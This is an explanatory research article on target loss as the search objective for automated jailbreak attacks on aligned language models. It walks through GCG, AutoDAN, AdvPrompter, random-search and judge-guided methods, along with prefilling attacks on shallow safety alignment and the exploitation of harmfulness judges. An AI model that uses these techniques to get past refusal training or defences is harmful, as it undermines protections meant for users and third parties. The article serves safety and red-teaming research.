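# Target loss as a search signal for adversarial prompts, and where it disagrees with harmfulness judges

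## What does it mean to score a prompt by a target continuation?

Target loss measures how unlikely a language model is to begin its answer to a given prompt with a fixed piece of text, usually an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". The lower the loss, the more probable that opening. Researchers use target loss to search automatically for prompts that get past a model's training to refuse. It doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer does what the prompt asked, so researchers usually have a judge read the finished answer to check that.

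A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each vocabulary item coming next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model trained only on internet text often doesn't follow instructions, so developers train it further. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) describes the two usual techniques, which are instruction tuning, where the model trains on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards outputs that human raters prefer. Developers also use such training to make a model decline certain requests. This lowers the probability that its response to them opens with words like "Sure" and raises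 the probability of openings like "I'm sorry".

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to look for prompts that undo this. First, real adversaries will look for them, and a developer would rather find them first. Second, worst-case inputs matter even to people who expect no attacker, just as an engineer might want to know how a self-driving car behaves in the worst conditions. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, add that some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing, and that the inputs behind them can be too strange for a person to think of. Automated search helps with both problems, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues showed that the text attacks of early 2023 could miss a working input even when the researchers had guaranteed that one existed.

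### The target and its loss

A search needs a score to rank candidate prompts. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the search method GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They considered scoring a prompt by the probability of one complete answer, but rejected this because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single string of added text that would work on many. So they scored a prompt by the probability of the opening alone, using an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot". They assumed that if this is the model's most likely opening, the model will probably go on to fulfil the request.

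Carlini and colleagues had made the same assumption a month earlier and reported that a model which begins with harmful text tends to continue with it. They also targeted a short fixed opening because it takes less computation. Optimising a property of the whole answer requires generating that answer token by token and then computing gradients back through every step, whereas a fixed opening needs only one pass through the model.

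A target continuation can be too short. Zou and colleagues point out that a prompt could make "Sure" very likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. A target that also repeats the request is harder to make likely this way.

Write x for the prompt and t₁ … tₙ for the tokens of the target. The target loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

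where the sum runs over the n target tokens and the logarithm is natural. Here x means everything the model receives before its answer begins. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, spells this out: system prompt, chat formatting, the user's request and whatever text the search has added. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target, and it has no upper limit. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the sum of the logs is the log of that product, and exp(−L) gives back the probability of the whole target.

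### A loss worked by hand

Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline limericks, and a user asks for a limerick about a teapot. The target is "Sure, here is", which is four tokens counting the comma. The table gives invented probabilities for the target after the plain request and after a reworded version that the model is less likely to decline.

| Target token | Plain request: probability | Plain request: −log p | Reworded: probability | Reworded: −log p |
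|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| "," | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| "here" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "is" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole target | 0.07 | 2.68 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

The plain request has a loss of 2.68, and exp(−2.68) is about 0.07, so the model gives this opening a 7% chance. Rewording the request lowers the loss to 0.89 and raises the chance to 41%.

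Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 0.67 and 0.22 here. For a single fixed target, this doesn't change which prompt ranks higher, but it does change what the number means. Converting 0.67 back into a probability gives 0.51, the typical (geometric mean) probability of one token, which is about seven times the probability of the whole opening. Researchers often average over requests as well. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, sums over the tokens of each target and then averages over the requests in its training set.

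Each probability in the lower rows assumes that the earlier target tokens are already in place. The 0.80 for the comma, for example, is the probability of a comma *after "Sure"*, a word the model would produce only one time in ten. Scoring tokens this way is called teacher forcing, a term from the training of language models. The loss takes little compute because the whole text is known in advance and one pass scores every position. But when the loss is averaged over tokens, probable later tokens can hide an improbable start. If the limerick target is extended by six tokens, each with probability 0.99 given the ones before, the sum for the plain request rises only from 2.68 to 2.74, while the average drops from 0.67 to 0.27, even though the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before.

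Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. Some added strings failed despite a low overall loss. In those cases, the loss was far higher on the first token of the target than on the rest, and the model began with a refusal and kept refusing. Liao and Sun connect this to exposure bias, the mismatch between scoring a model on supplied text and letting it continue from its own output.

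### From probabilities to written text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Jones and colleagues note that if the whole target has a probability of at least one half, greedy decoding will produce it. The target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can't reach one half unless each of them does, and a token with more than half the probability is always the most probable at its step. The guarantee therefore holds for a summed loss of up to 0.69.

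Greedy decoding can also write the full target when the loss is outside the guarantee. The reworded limerick request has a loss of 0.89, yet each of the target's four tokens has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks all four. Jones and colleagues report that this happens often, at probabilities well below one half. In the limerick example, the search still has a loss of 0.89 to reduce, although the opening is already settled. Xiao and colleagues criticize this because a search that averages over many requests keeps working on those where it has already succeeded.

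"Cross-entropy" can mean either the sum over tokens or the per-token average, and the guarantee also helps tell which one a published figure is. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that made Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact string. GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings, with a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.3. If that were a sum, and the model decoded greedily, each of the 43% of failures would have a loss of at least 0.69. The failures alone would then bring the mean to about 0.3, so the successes would need losses near zero. The figure is therefore very likely a per-token average. The benchmark's strings have a mean length of 16 tokens, so an average of 0.3 corresponds to a sum of nearly 5, or a probability below 1% for the whole string, compared with 74% if 0.3 were the sum.

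With sampling, software draws each token at random according to its probability. If nothing else changes the distribution, exp(−L) is how often the target appears. Many systems lower the "temperature", which sharpens the distribution, or cut off unlikely tokens, and exp(−L) then only approximates that frequency. Repeated draws matter more. Under greedy decoding the limerick model refuses the plain request every time (assuming that some refusal word has more than a 10% chance), but in eight independent samples there is a 43% chance that at least one opens with the target. Similarly, Zou and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a success if any of them showed the behaviour.

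### Judges and attack success rate

A judge is a model or classifier that takes a request and the full response and classifies the response as harmful or not. In the limerick case, it would classify the response by whether it contains a limerick. The attack success rate is the share of test requests whose responses count as harmful under a stated criterion, such as a judge's verdict. Stating the criterion matters because it has varied a great deal.

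In one paper, Zou and colleagues counted only an exact match when the aim was a fixed string, but any reasonable attempt when the aim was to get a request carried out, and they said that the second criterion could require human judgment. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes its own rule as following theirs, but the rule is a list of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and an attack succeeds if none of them appears in the output. This rule doesn't take the request into account, so it isn't a judge in the sense above. It can also count a compliant answer as a refusal, because "Hello!" is on the list.

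Liao and Sun generally required a keyword list and a trained classifier to agree. Xiao and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. An 80% success rate measures something different under each rule, and the judges also make errors.

A researcher can compute the loss from the prompt, the fixed text and the model's probabilities, without having the model write anything. The judge sees only the request and the model's reply, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose the limerick model replies "Of course! There once was a teapot from Spain" and finishes the verse. The judge counts this as a success, though the loss on "Sure, here is" may be high. If the model instead replies "Sure, here is why I don't write limericks", the judge counts a failure, though the loss may be close to zero. Most studies use the loss to choose the prompt and the judge to produce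 the results they report.

### Where the objective came from

The idea predates chatbots that refuse requests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that would produce a chosen prediction when attached to any input. Their "attack success rate" on a reading-comprehension task was the share of the model's answers that exactly matched the chosen one. They also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator, using an objective that already had most of its later form. It scored each target token given the trigger and the earlier target tokens. The targets differed from later ones because Wallace and colleagues thought it impossible to force one specific text after every input. They instead used a set of thirty handwritten racist statements, hoped for output with similar content, and read 100 samples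 by hand to check.

The 2019 formula sums log(1 − p) over the target tokens, while later work sums −log p. Both fall as p rises, but they reward different improvements. Raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers −log p by about 0.10 and log(1 − p) by only 0.01. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers −log p by 0.01 and log(1 − p) by 0.22. The 2019 version therefore gives the most reward for making likely tokens nearly certain, while the later version gives the most for making unlikely tokens more likely. The later version seems to fit better when a model's refusal depends on its first word.

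*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used prompt search to study what models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a masked word, had learned in training, rather than to attack them. It searched for prompts that made the right label as probable as possible at the masked position. With such a prompt, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. The target was one token long, but several words could stand for the same label, and their probabilities were added together. GCG's loss has no such sum and counts only one wording.

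Jones and colleagues extended the approach to longer outputs and to auditing. They searched jointly for a prompt and an output that scored well on a chosen property, and they required that greedy decoding from the prompt produce the output. This requirement has no usable gradient because picking the top token is a discrete step, so they replaced it with the log-probability of the output given the prompt, summed over the output's tokens. When the output is fixed, this sum is the target loss with its sign reversed. They tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were plain text predictors. When Carlini and colleagues tried the same search method on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, it succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% on GPT-2.

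GCG appeared a month later and closed much of that gap with hardly any change to the objective. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the elements of their method had already existed in very similar forms. On the exact-string task with Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings, AutoPrompt's search on 25%, and two other earlier methods on none, so most of the gain on that task came from the search procedure. The loss is still in use, although the models have been replaced. *Claudini* runs more than thirty existing attack methods against the formula given above, under the name "token-forcing loss", and Xiao and colleagues start from the same sum.

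## How does the score guide a search?

A language model gives the probability of an answer for a given prompt. Someone testing the model's refusals works in reverse, starting with how the answer should begin and looking for a prompt that leads to it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) explains that ordinary language models offer no direct way to get from an answer back to a prompt, which is why many methods search for one by trial and error.

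The search takes a starting prompt, proposes altered versions, computes the target loss of each, keeps the best and repeats. In the limerick example, it would keep the rewording that lowered the loss from 2.68 to 0.89 and propose changes to it in the next round. The search can keep a change even if it's too small to stop the refusal. If a new word raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, greedy decoding still produces a refusal, but the loss drops by 1.1 and the search can build on that change.

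Methods differ in how they generate candidate prompts and in what information they use from the loss. GCG uses both the gradient and the value of the loss. Other methods use only the value, or only the ranking of candidates by loss.

### Using the gradient to choose token changes

If a search can change twenty tokens of a prompt and the model's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to change a single token, which is too many to score at every step. Zou and colleagues narrow them down with the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's input. The model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers, so the gradient can be computed even though swapping one token for another isn't a small change. One gradient computation estimates how each possible single-token swap would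 change the loss.

The estimates are rough because they extrapolate linearly from the current token to one that may be far away. GCG uses them only to make a shortlist for each position. It then draws a random sample from the shortlists, computes the exact loss for each sampled change and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The table shows one step with invented numbers. The search can replace the last word of "Write a limerick about a teapot, thanks", and the current loss is 2.68.

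| Replacement for "thanks" | Change in loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| "please" | −1.4 | 2.75 |
| "quickly" | −0.9 | 1.95 |
| "today" | −0.5 | 2.40 |

"Please" has the best estimate, but the exact loss is slightly higher than before, so the search picks "quickly".

AutoPrompt's search already worked in much the same way, but it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions at once. Zou and colleagues attribute much of GCG's lead over AutoPrompt to this difference, since both methods computed the same number of exact losses per step.

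GCG searches for one string that works on many requests by summing the losses and gradients over them. It starts with a single request and adds another whenever the current string succeeds on every request included so far.

### Searching without a gradient

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, but computing the loss requires only the probabilities the model assigns to the target tokens. Several methods use only these probabilities.

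Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, wanted readable prompts and argued that the gradient is a poor guide to choosing meaningful words. They used a genetic algorithm instead, which keeps a population of prompts and breeds new ones from the most successful. Each prompt's fitness is the negative of its target loss. The fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, so the best loss never gets worse. The algorithm picks parents for the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to exp(−L), the probability of the target. In the limerick example, the reworded request would become a parent about six times as often as the plain one (0.41 against 0.07).

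In AutoDAN, parent prompts exchange sentences, and a language model rewrites some of the results. The algorithm also scores words by the average fitness of the prompts that contain them, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. Without this word-level step, the loss stopped improving early. Regardless of the loss, the search ends when the target model's answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, or when the search runs out of rounds.

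The random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) needs only the log-probability of a single target token, such as "Sure", at the start of the answer. It changes a few neighbouring tokens in the prompt at random and keeps the change if that log-probability rises. A one-word target allows the change of subject that Zou and colleagues had warned about. The attack also places the request inside a long handwritten template that tells the model how to begin and lay out its answer, which probably makes a change of subject less likely, as a longer target does in GCG. The paper reports success on all 50 test requests for every model it attacked this way, including Llama-2 and GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the template alone reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results don't measure what the search contributes.

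*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses no template. The simplest form of its method swaps tokens at random and keeps the version with the lowest loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 42% of requests, compared with 45% for GCG with the same compute budget, a difference within the margin of error. The gradient therefore added little beyond the loss values on this one older model.

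### Letting another model write the candidates

Random token changes usually produce gibberish, which a filter can detect. One alternative is to have a second language model write the candidates and use the loss to choose among them.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains such a writer. The writer extends a request one token at a time, suggesting several likely next tokens at each step. The method scores each extension by its target loss plus a penalty for unnatural text, and favours those with the lowest scores. It then trains the writer on the best finished texts, so its later suggestions are better. After training, the writer needs only a second or two per request and no search, because it has learned to produce text with a low target loss.

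Paulus and colleagues also divide each target token's loss term by its position, so that the second token counts half as much as the first and the third a third as much. For the plain limerick request, this raises the share of the loss that comes from "Sure" from 86% to 94%. The weighting reduces the problem that Liao and Sun found in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where probable later tokens can make up for an improbable first one.

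*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) goes further and turns the ranking into written advice. Its method revises a set of instructions for writing prompts, using a language model in three roles. As the attacker, the model follows the current instructions to write a batch of prompts, which the method sorts from lowest to highest target loss. In its feedback role, the model reads the sorted list and explains what the better prompts have in common. As the refiner, it uses this explanation to rewrite the instructions. If the best limerick prompts all mentioned a birthday card and the worst were bare commands, the feedback might be that an occasion helps, and the refiner would add an instruction to include one.

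The feedback model receives the prompts sorted by loss, without the loss values. In early trials, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave models the prompts in random order with their losses attached, and the weaker models they used failed to sort them correctly. Sorting the prompts beforehand avoids this problem, but it omits how much better one prompt is than the next.

The loss is also used to score the intermediate steps. A set of instructions has no target loss of its own because the tested model never sees it, so the method gives it the lowest loss among the prompts that the attacker wrote from it. Sabbaghi and colleagues use the lowest rather than the average because one working prompt is enough, but a lucky prompt can then make mediocre instructions look good. At each round, the method produces several revisions of the best instructions and adds them to a list of the lowest-loss sets found so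 far. If every revision scores worse than an older set, the search goes back to the older one. Sabbaghi and colleagues compare this to a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Their method uses the loss as the grade, so it doesn't need a separately trained grader.

To check that the ranking matters, Sabbaghi and colleagues took ten tasks on which the method had succeeded after more than one round and reran them with the prompts in the wrong order. The method succeeded on five tasks with the order reversed and on four with it shuffled. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the ranking, because they chose tasks on which the correct order had worked, and a second run with that order might have failed on some of them too. In a separate check of 100 rounds of feedback, the revised instructions on average made the attacker more likely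 to write low-loss prompts again, relative to high-loss ones, although the last two prompts in the list did not fit this pattern.

All of these methods need probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. Testers can instead compute the loss on open models and try the resulting prompts on the closed model. When Sabbaghi and colleagues did this with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the lowest-loss prompt succeeded on at most 14% of requests. Trying every prompt from a search guided by one open model succeeded on up to 30%, and averaging the loss over three open models raised this to 56%.

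### Why the opening affects the rest of the answer

The target loss covers only the opening of the answer, but the opening affects the rest because the model continues from its own words. If the answer starts with "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot", a limerick is the likely continuation, since in ordinary writing such a sentence leads to a limerick far more often than to a refusal.

For a prompt x, the probability that the model produces the target and then complies is

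P(target and compliance | x) = P(target | x) × P(compliance | x, target)

The loss measures only the first factor, which equals exp(−L). The method assumes that the second is high, meaning that the model usually complies once it has produced the opening. The reworded limerick request gives the target a probability of 0.41, so its loss is 0.89 regardless of how often the model goes on to complete the poem. If the model completes the poem in 90% of the samples that start with the target, 37% of all samples will contain both the target and a poem. If it does so in only 20% of them, the figure is 8%.

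The premise could fail for a model trained to refuse, if the training taught it to stop and refuse at any point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that training mostly hadn't taught models to do this. They describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, but would write the rest with certainty if that token were in place. The complete answer has a probability of zero, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests even though only the first token prevents the answer.

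Qi and colleagues tested how close real models come to this, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the requests. The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers prefilled its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the same prefill reduced it from 85% to 1%. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the model likely to open with one.

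Qi and colleagues checked whether training had taken this shortcut by comparing the next-token probabilities of each model's chat and base versions at every position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues suggest that common training methods cause this. People who write example answers don't naturally begin a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it's rarely penalized for what follows one.

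They then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the beginnings of harmful ones. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42% with five prefilled tokens, 52% with ten and 57% with forty. This supports the premise less than it may seem to, because the prefilled text came from actual harmful answers, which probably commit a model to more than "Sure, here is" does, and because with five tokens the model gave a harmful answer less than half the time. But the base model gave harmful answers to only 69% of the requests, so prefilling forty tokens removed most of the effect of the safety training.

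The most direct evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. Afterwards, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time at every length they tested. GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 19% on Zou and colleagues' set of requests and from 37% to 18% on Qi and colleagues' own. If GCG worked only by changing the opening, its success rate should have fallen as low as prefilling's. One possible reason it didn't is that the string GCG adds to the prompt stays in the model's input throughout and can influence later tokens directly.

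Another experiment also suggests that the first tokens matter. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 89%. When Qi and colleagues limited how far training could shift the model's probabilities, most tightly on the first five tokens, the share rose only to 4.6%.

### Does this still hold for newer models?

Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024, and later work gives only a partial answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for signs in a model's internal state that the answer it is writing is harmful. Partway through the answer, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the internal state there. The signal of harmfulness at the marker becomes clearer as the answer gets longer, but it's much weaker at the answer's own tokens. A model can therefore carry information that its answer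 is harmful and still continue writing it, which would help explain why a few opening tokens have such lasting effects.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. It compares direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that introduces the training in stages. Averaged over three models, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, which also resisted prefilling better. The standard method therefore suppresses unsafe tokens beyond the opening, but much less strongly than the staged version. Neither paper establishes how deep safety training goes in the latest commercial models.

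Training a model to resist attacks can make it much less useful to target the opening of its answer. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 44% of requests with Llama-3-8B but on only 2% with a version trained this way. They attribute the drop to GCG's reliance on eliciting only a few tokens. Their own method uses the same kind of loss but still succeeded on 44% of requests with the resistant version, down from 88% with the original. Its prompts are readable and can reframe the whole request, so they may lower the loss by changing how the model treats the request, not only how it begins its answer.

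## Why use the loss instead of a judge model?

Researchers usually report a judge's verdicts, but their searches rank prompts by target loss. A search could instead have the model answer every candidate prompt and keep the prompts whose answers the judge counts as successes. The main problem is that the judge gives every refusal the same verdict, so the search can't rank prompts that the model refuses. Verdicts also take more computation than the loss, because the model has to write an answer before the judge can assess it. The loss has drawbacks too, and some researchers have rejected it for certain kinds of search.

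### Telling one refusal from another

When a rewording of the limerick request raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, the loss drops, even though greedy decoding still produces a refusal. A judge would give both versions the same verdict.

A judge could detect the same difference, but only if the model sampled many answers, whereas computing the loss takes one pass per version. Suppose the model writes a limerick exactly when its answer starts with "Sure". A hundred answers to the original version then have a 37% chance of containing no limerick. The expected gap between the two success rates reaches twice its standard error only at about 400 answers per version.

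A fixed prompt also has the same loss every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas sampled answers vary. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) faced this variation in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, which uses a judge to guide the search. At each step, the model writes one answer by greedy decoding and one by random sampling. Leaving out the random answer when ranking candidate prompts made the search more stable. The judge's scores also shifted slightly with the amount of padding used to make answers in a batch equally long, so the researchers padded every answer to one fixed length.

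A judge can give more than a yes or a no, because it is usually a language model and its verdict has a probability. Geisler and colleagues used this to build a graded score from HarmBench's judge:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(other))

Here p(other) is the probability of the judge's most likely reply other than "yes". If the judge assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and 0.60 to "no", the score is 0.33. Geisler and colleagues found that the scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and gave the search little guidance.

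The judge also often gave short answers a score of zero. That makes sense for measuring success rates, and Sabbaghi and colleagues, who used the same judge with slightly modified HarmBench instructions, told it not to count vague or very short answers. But it doesn't help a search that needs to reward promising starts. Geisler and colleagues partly made up for this by having the judge score each answer at several lengths, so a harmful beginning could raise the score even if the model later changed course.

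The method also keeps a fixed affirmative text and gives it a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the judge's score. This gives the search a target even when the model refuses every time. In one run on Llama 3 8B, the loss on this text fell over the first steps. The model gave its first harmful randomly sampled answer at step 7 and its first harmful greedy answer at step 17, and after that the loss on the fixed text rose again. In this run, the fixed text seems to have mattered mostly at the start, before the model gave any answers that the judge scored as harmful.

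Sabbaghi and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no judge can check a finished prompt but can't grade the steps that lead to it. They ran their loss-guided method and PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, using the same attacker model for both. PAIR is an earlier method in which the attacker model revises its prompts after seeing the tested model's replies. After the third round, PAIR succeeded on only two more tasks (11% of its successes), while the loss-guided method succeeded on about 11 more (37% of its successes). This implies that the two methods were fairly close over the first three rounds, with about 16 successes for PAIR and 19 for the loss-guided method, and that most of the difference came later. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, PAIR tends to drift away from the original request after a few refusals.

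This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the loss-guided method also has separate feedback and rewriting steps and can go back to earlier instructions. The experiment with reversed and shuffled rankings is better evidence that the order of the prompts matters, but it compares a correct ranking with wrong ones. A direct test would run the same search twice, once with the loss and once with a judge's scores.

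### What each score costs

Suppose the limerick request is 50 tokens including chat formatting, the model's reply is 60 tokens, and the judge reads 300 tokens of instructions, request and reply. The table shows the work needed to score one candidate prompt.

| | Target loss | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the tested model reads or writes | 54 | 110 |
| Passes through the tested model | 1 | 60 |
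| Tokens the judge reads | 0 | 300 |
| Passes through the judge | 0 | 1 |

The number of passes matters most for speed, because the 60 passes have to run one after another.

Geisler and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor and found that a step of ordinary GCG took 1.3 seconds, including 1.2 seconds to compute the exact loss of about 500 candidates. Generating a single answer of 128 tokens also took 1.2 seconds. If the model answered every candidate one at a time, each step would take about ten minutes. Generating many answers in parallel would be much faster, but each answer would still need 128 passes through the model.

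Their own method avoids the problem by having the judge score only a few texts instead of every candidate. These are a couple of answers the model writes to the current prompt, the fixed text, and the best harmful answer found so far. The search then ranks the candidates by how much more likely they make the high-scoring texts and how much less likely they make the low-scoring ones.

A step of this method took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short and harmless, and up to 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. In the slowest case, the judge took only 0.6 seconds, while writing the answers took 3.4 and ranking the candidates took 8.9. Ranking was slow because the search had to compute the likelihood of whole answers instead of a short target. Most of the extra time therefore comes from working with longer texts, and a faster judge would save little.

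A search whose steps each take little compute may still need a lot of compute overall. In a timed comparison on 50 requests, Geisler and colleagues let ordinary GCG run for ten times its usual number of steps. On Llama 3 8B, the judge-based searches still had a higher success rate at most running times. Saving compute is therefore a strong reason not to generate an answer for every candidate, but it doesn't justify scoring only a fixed opening.

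Sabbaghi and colleagues use the loss to rank attempts and the judge only to check whether one of them has worked. Their method computes the loss about eight times for each full answer it requests from the tested model.

### How much is the gradient worth?

A judge's score normally provides no gradient for the prompt, because picking each token of the answer is a discrete step. Geisler and colleagues instead use the gradients of the answers' likelihoods, weighting each one by how that answer's score compares with the scores of the others. This pushes the search towards the more harmful answers. When all the scores are equal, as they often are while the model refuses, the weights are zero, so the researchers add a small constant that pushes the search away from its current answers in that case.

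The gradient is probably less important than the other advantages. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues separated the score's two uses, proposing token changes and choosing among them. Proposing changes at random worked worse than using a gradient, but random changes selected with the judge-based score still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Similarly, Nurlanov and colleagues found a near-tie between GCG and a search without gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In both cases, the search could work without the gradient as long as it had a good way to compare candidates.

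### Keeping the judge's errors out of the search

A search that maximises a judge's score will favour answers the judge wrongly rates as harmful as well as answers that really are harmful. A search on target loss avoids this because the judge has no part in choosing the prompt. The judge may still misclassify some of the final answers, but the search hasn't selected for those mistakes.

Geisler and colleagues' results offer a rough check. They also tried both objectives with projected gradient descent, which adjusts a continuous version of the prompt and then converts it back to tokens. The judge-based search used a smaller HarmBench judge, and HarmBench's main judge evaluated the results. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models they tested.

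| Search objective | Smaller judge, 128 tokens | Main judge, 128 tokens | Main judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| Smaller judge's score | 74% | 62% | 70% |

When both judges assessed answers of 128 tokens, they differed by 3 percentage points on the search that used target loss and by 13 points on the one that used the smaller judge, as one would expect if the second search had exploited that judge's errors. However, the 13-point gap shrinks to 4 points when the main judge assesses the longer answers, so much of the disagreement may have been about answers that were cut off early. The judge-based search also did better than the loss-based one under every measure in the table. It probably exploited some of the judge's errors, but they don't explain its whole advantage unless the two HarmBench judges make the same mistakes.

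Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a search can exploit automated judges in this way. They tested twelve published defences against stronger attacks than the original evaluations used, and checked every successful attack by hand.

They also describe a search that exploited the likelihood of a target. One of the defences, StruQ, trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The researchers trained an attacker model to write text that would make the defended model produce a target phrase, and rewarded it according to how likely the phrase became. In one run, the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding text. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. Using the loss keeps a judge's errors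 out of the search, but the search can still make a text likely in ways unrelated to what the researchers wanted to test.

### A case for rejecting both

In one attack by Nasr and colleagues, a language model proposes new prompts based on earlier attempts and their results. They give this model the tested system's outputs, along with written feedback and a numerical score from a critic model. They decided against a yes-or-no score because they argue that the search could not measure progress with it and would amount to random search. They also rejected the loss, dismissing log-probability as "also not useful".

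The setting suggests some reasons for this choice. They used the attack mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as calendars and messaging. The attack text is in data the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out an action the attacker chose. The agent may take several steps before that action and can describe them in many ways, so the probability of one fixed opening may be a poor predictor of what the agent eventually does.

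Written feedback may also be more useful to a language model that is revising a prompt. If the limerick model replied with a haiku, a critic could point out that it wrote a poem but in the wrong form. The loss on "Sure, here is" wouldn't show this. But the two kinds of feedback can be combined, as in Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, which turns a ranking by loss into written advice.

Nasr and colleagues did use numerical scores in other cases. When the defence was a separate filter that blocks suspicious text, they gave the search the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Their other automated attacks also used likelihood. The reinforcement learning attack, which trains the attacker model as it goes, used the perplexity of the target text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so for a fixed target it ranks prompts in the same order as the loss.

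For two of the defences, the reinforcement learning attack added a score from HarmBench's classifier to the perplexity. One was Circuit Breakers, the training method behind the resistant version of Llama-3-8B on which GCG almost always failed. The new attack succeeded on every request tested, but we can't tell from this how much the classifier helped, because the attack also searched in a very different way from GCG. The other defence was RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. There the attack's success rate was 98%, only slightly higher than the 96% reached by a gradient attack that used only the loss.

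A more practical objection is that computing the loss requires the tested model's probabilities. Sabbaghi and colleagues treated Llama-3.1-405B as a closed model even though its weights are public, because it was too large for their hardware and the service that ran it didn't provide full probabilities. They also treated GPT-4o as closed. Earlier researchers had found a way to reconstruct a GPT-4 model's probabilities from the five that OpenAI revealed for each token, but OpenAI could stop revealing those at any time. A judge requires only the text of the answer, so it works with any system a tester can query.

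### Using the loss to compare search methods

*Claudini* uses the loss to compare search methods as well as the prompts each method finds. Its AI agents write an algorithm, run it with a fixed amount of computation, check the average loss it reached and then revise it. They start with existing methods and their results, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agents could improve on those methods.

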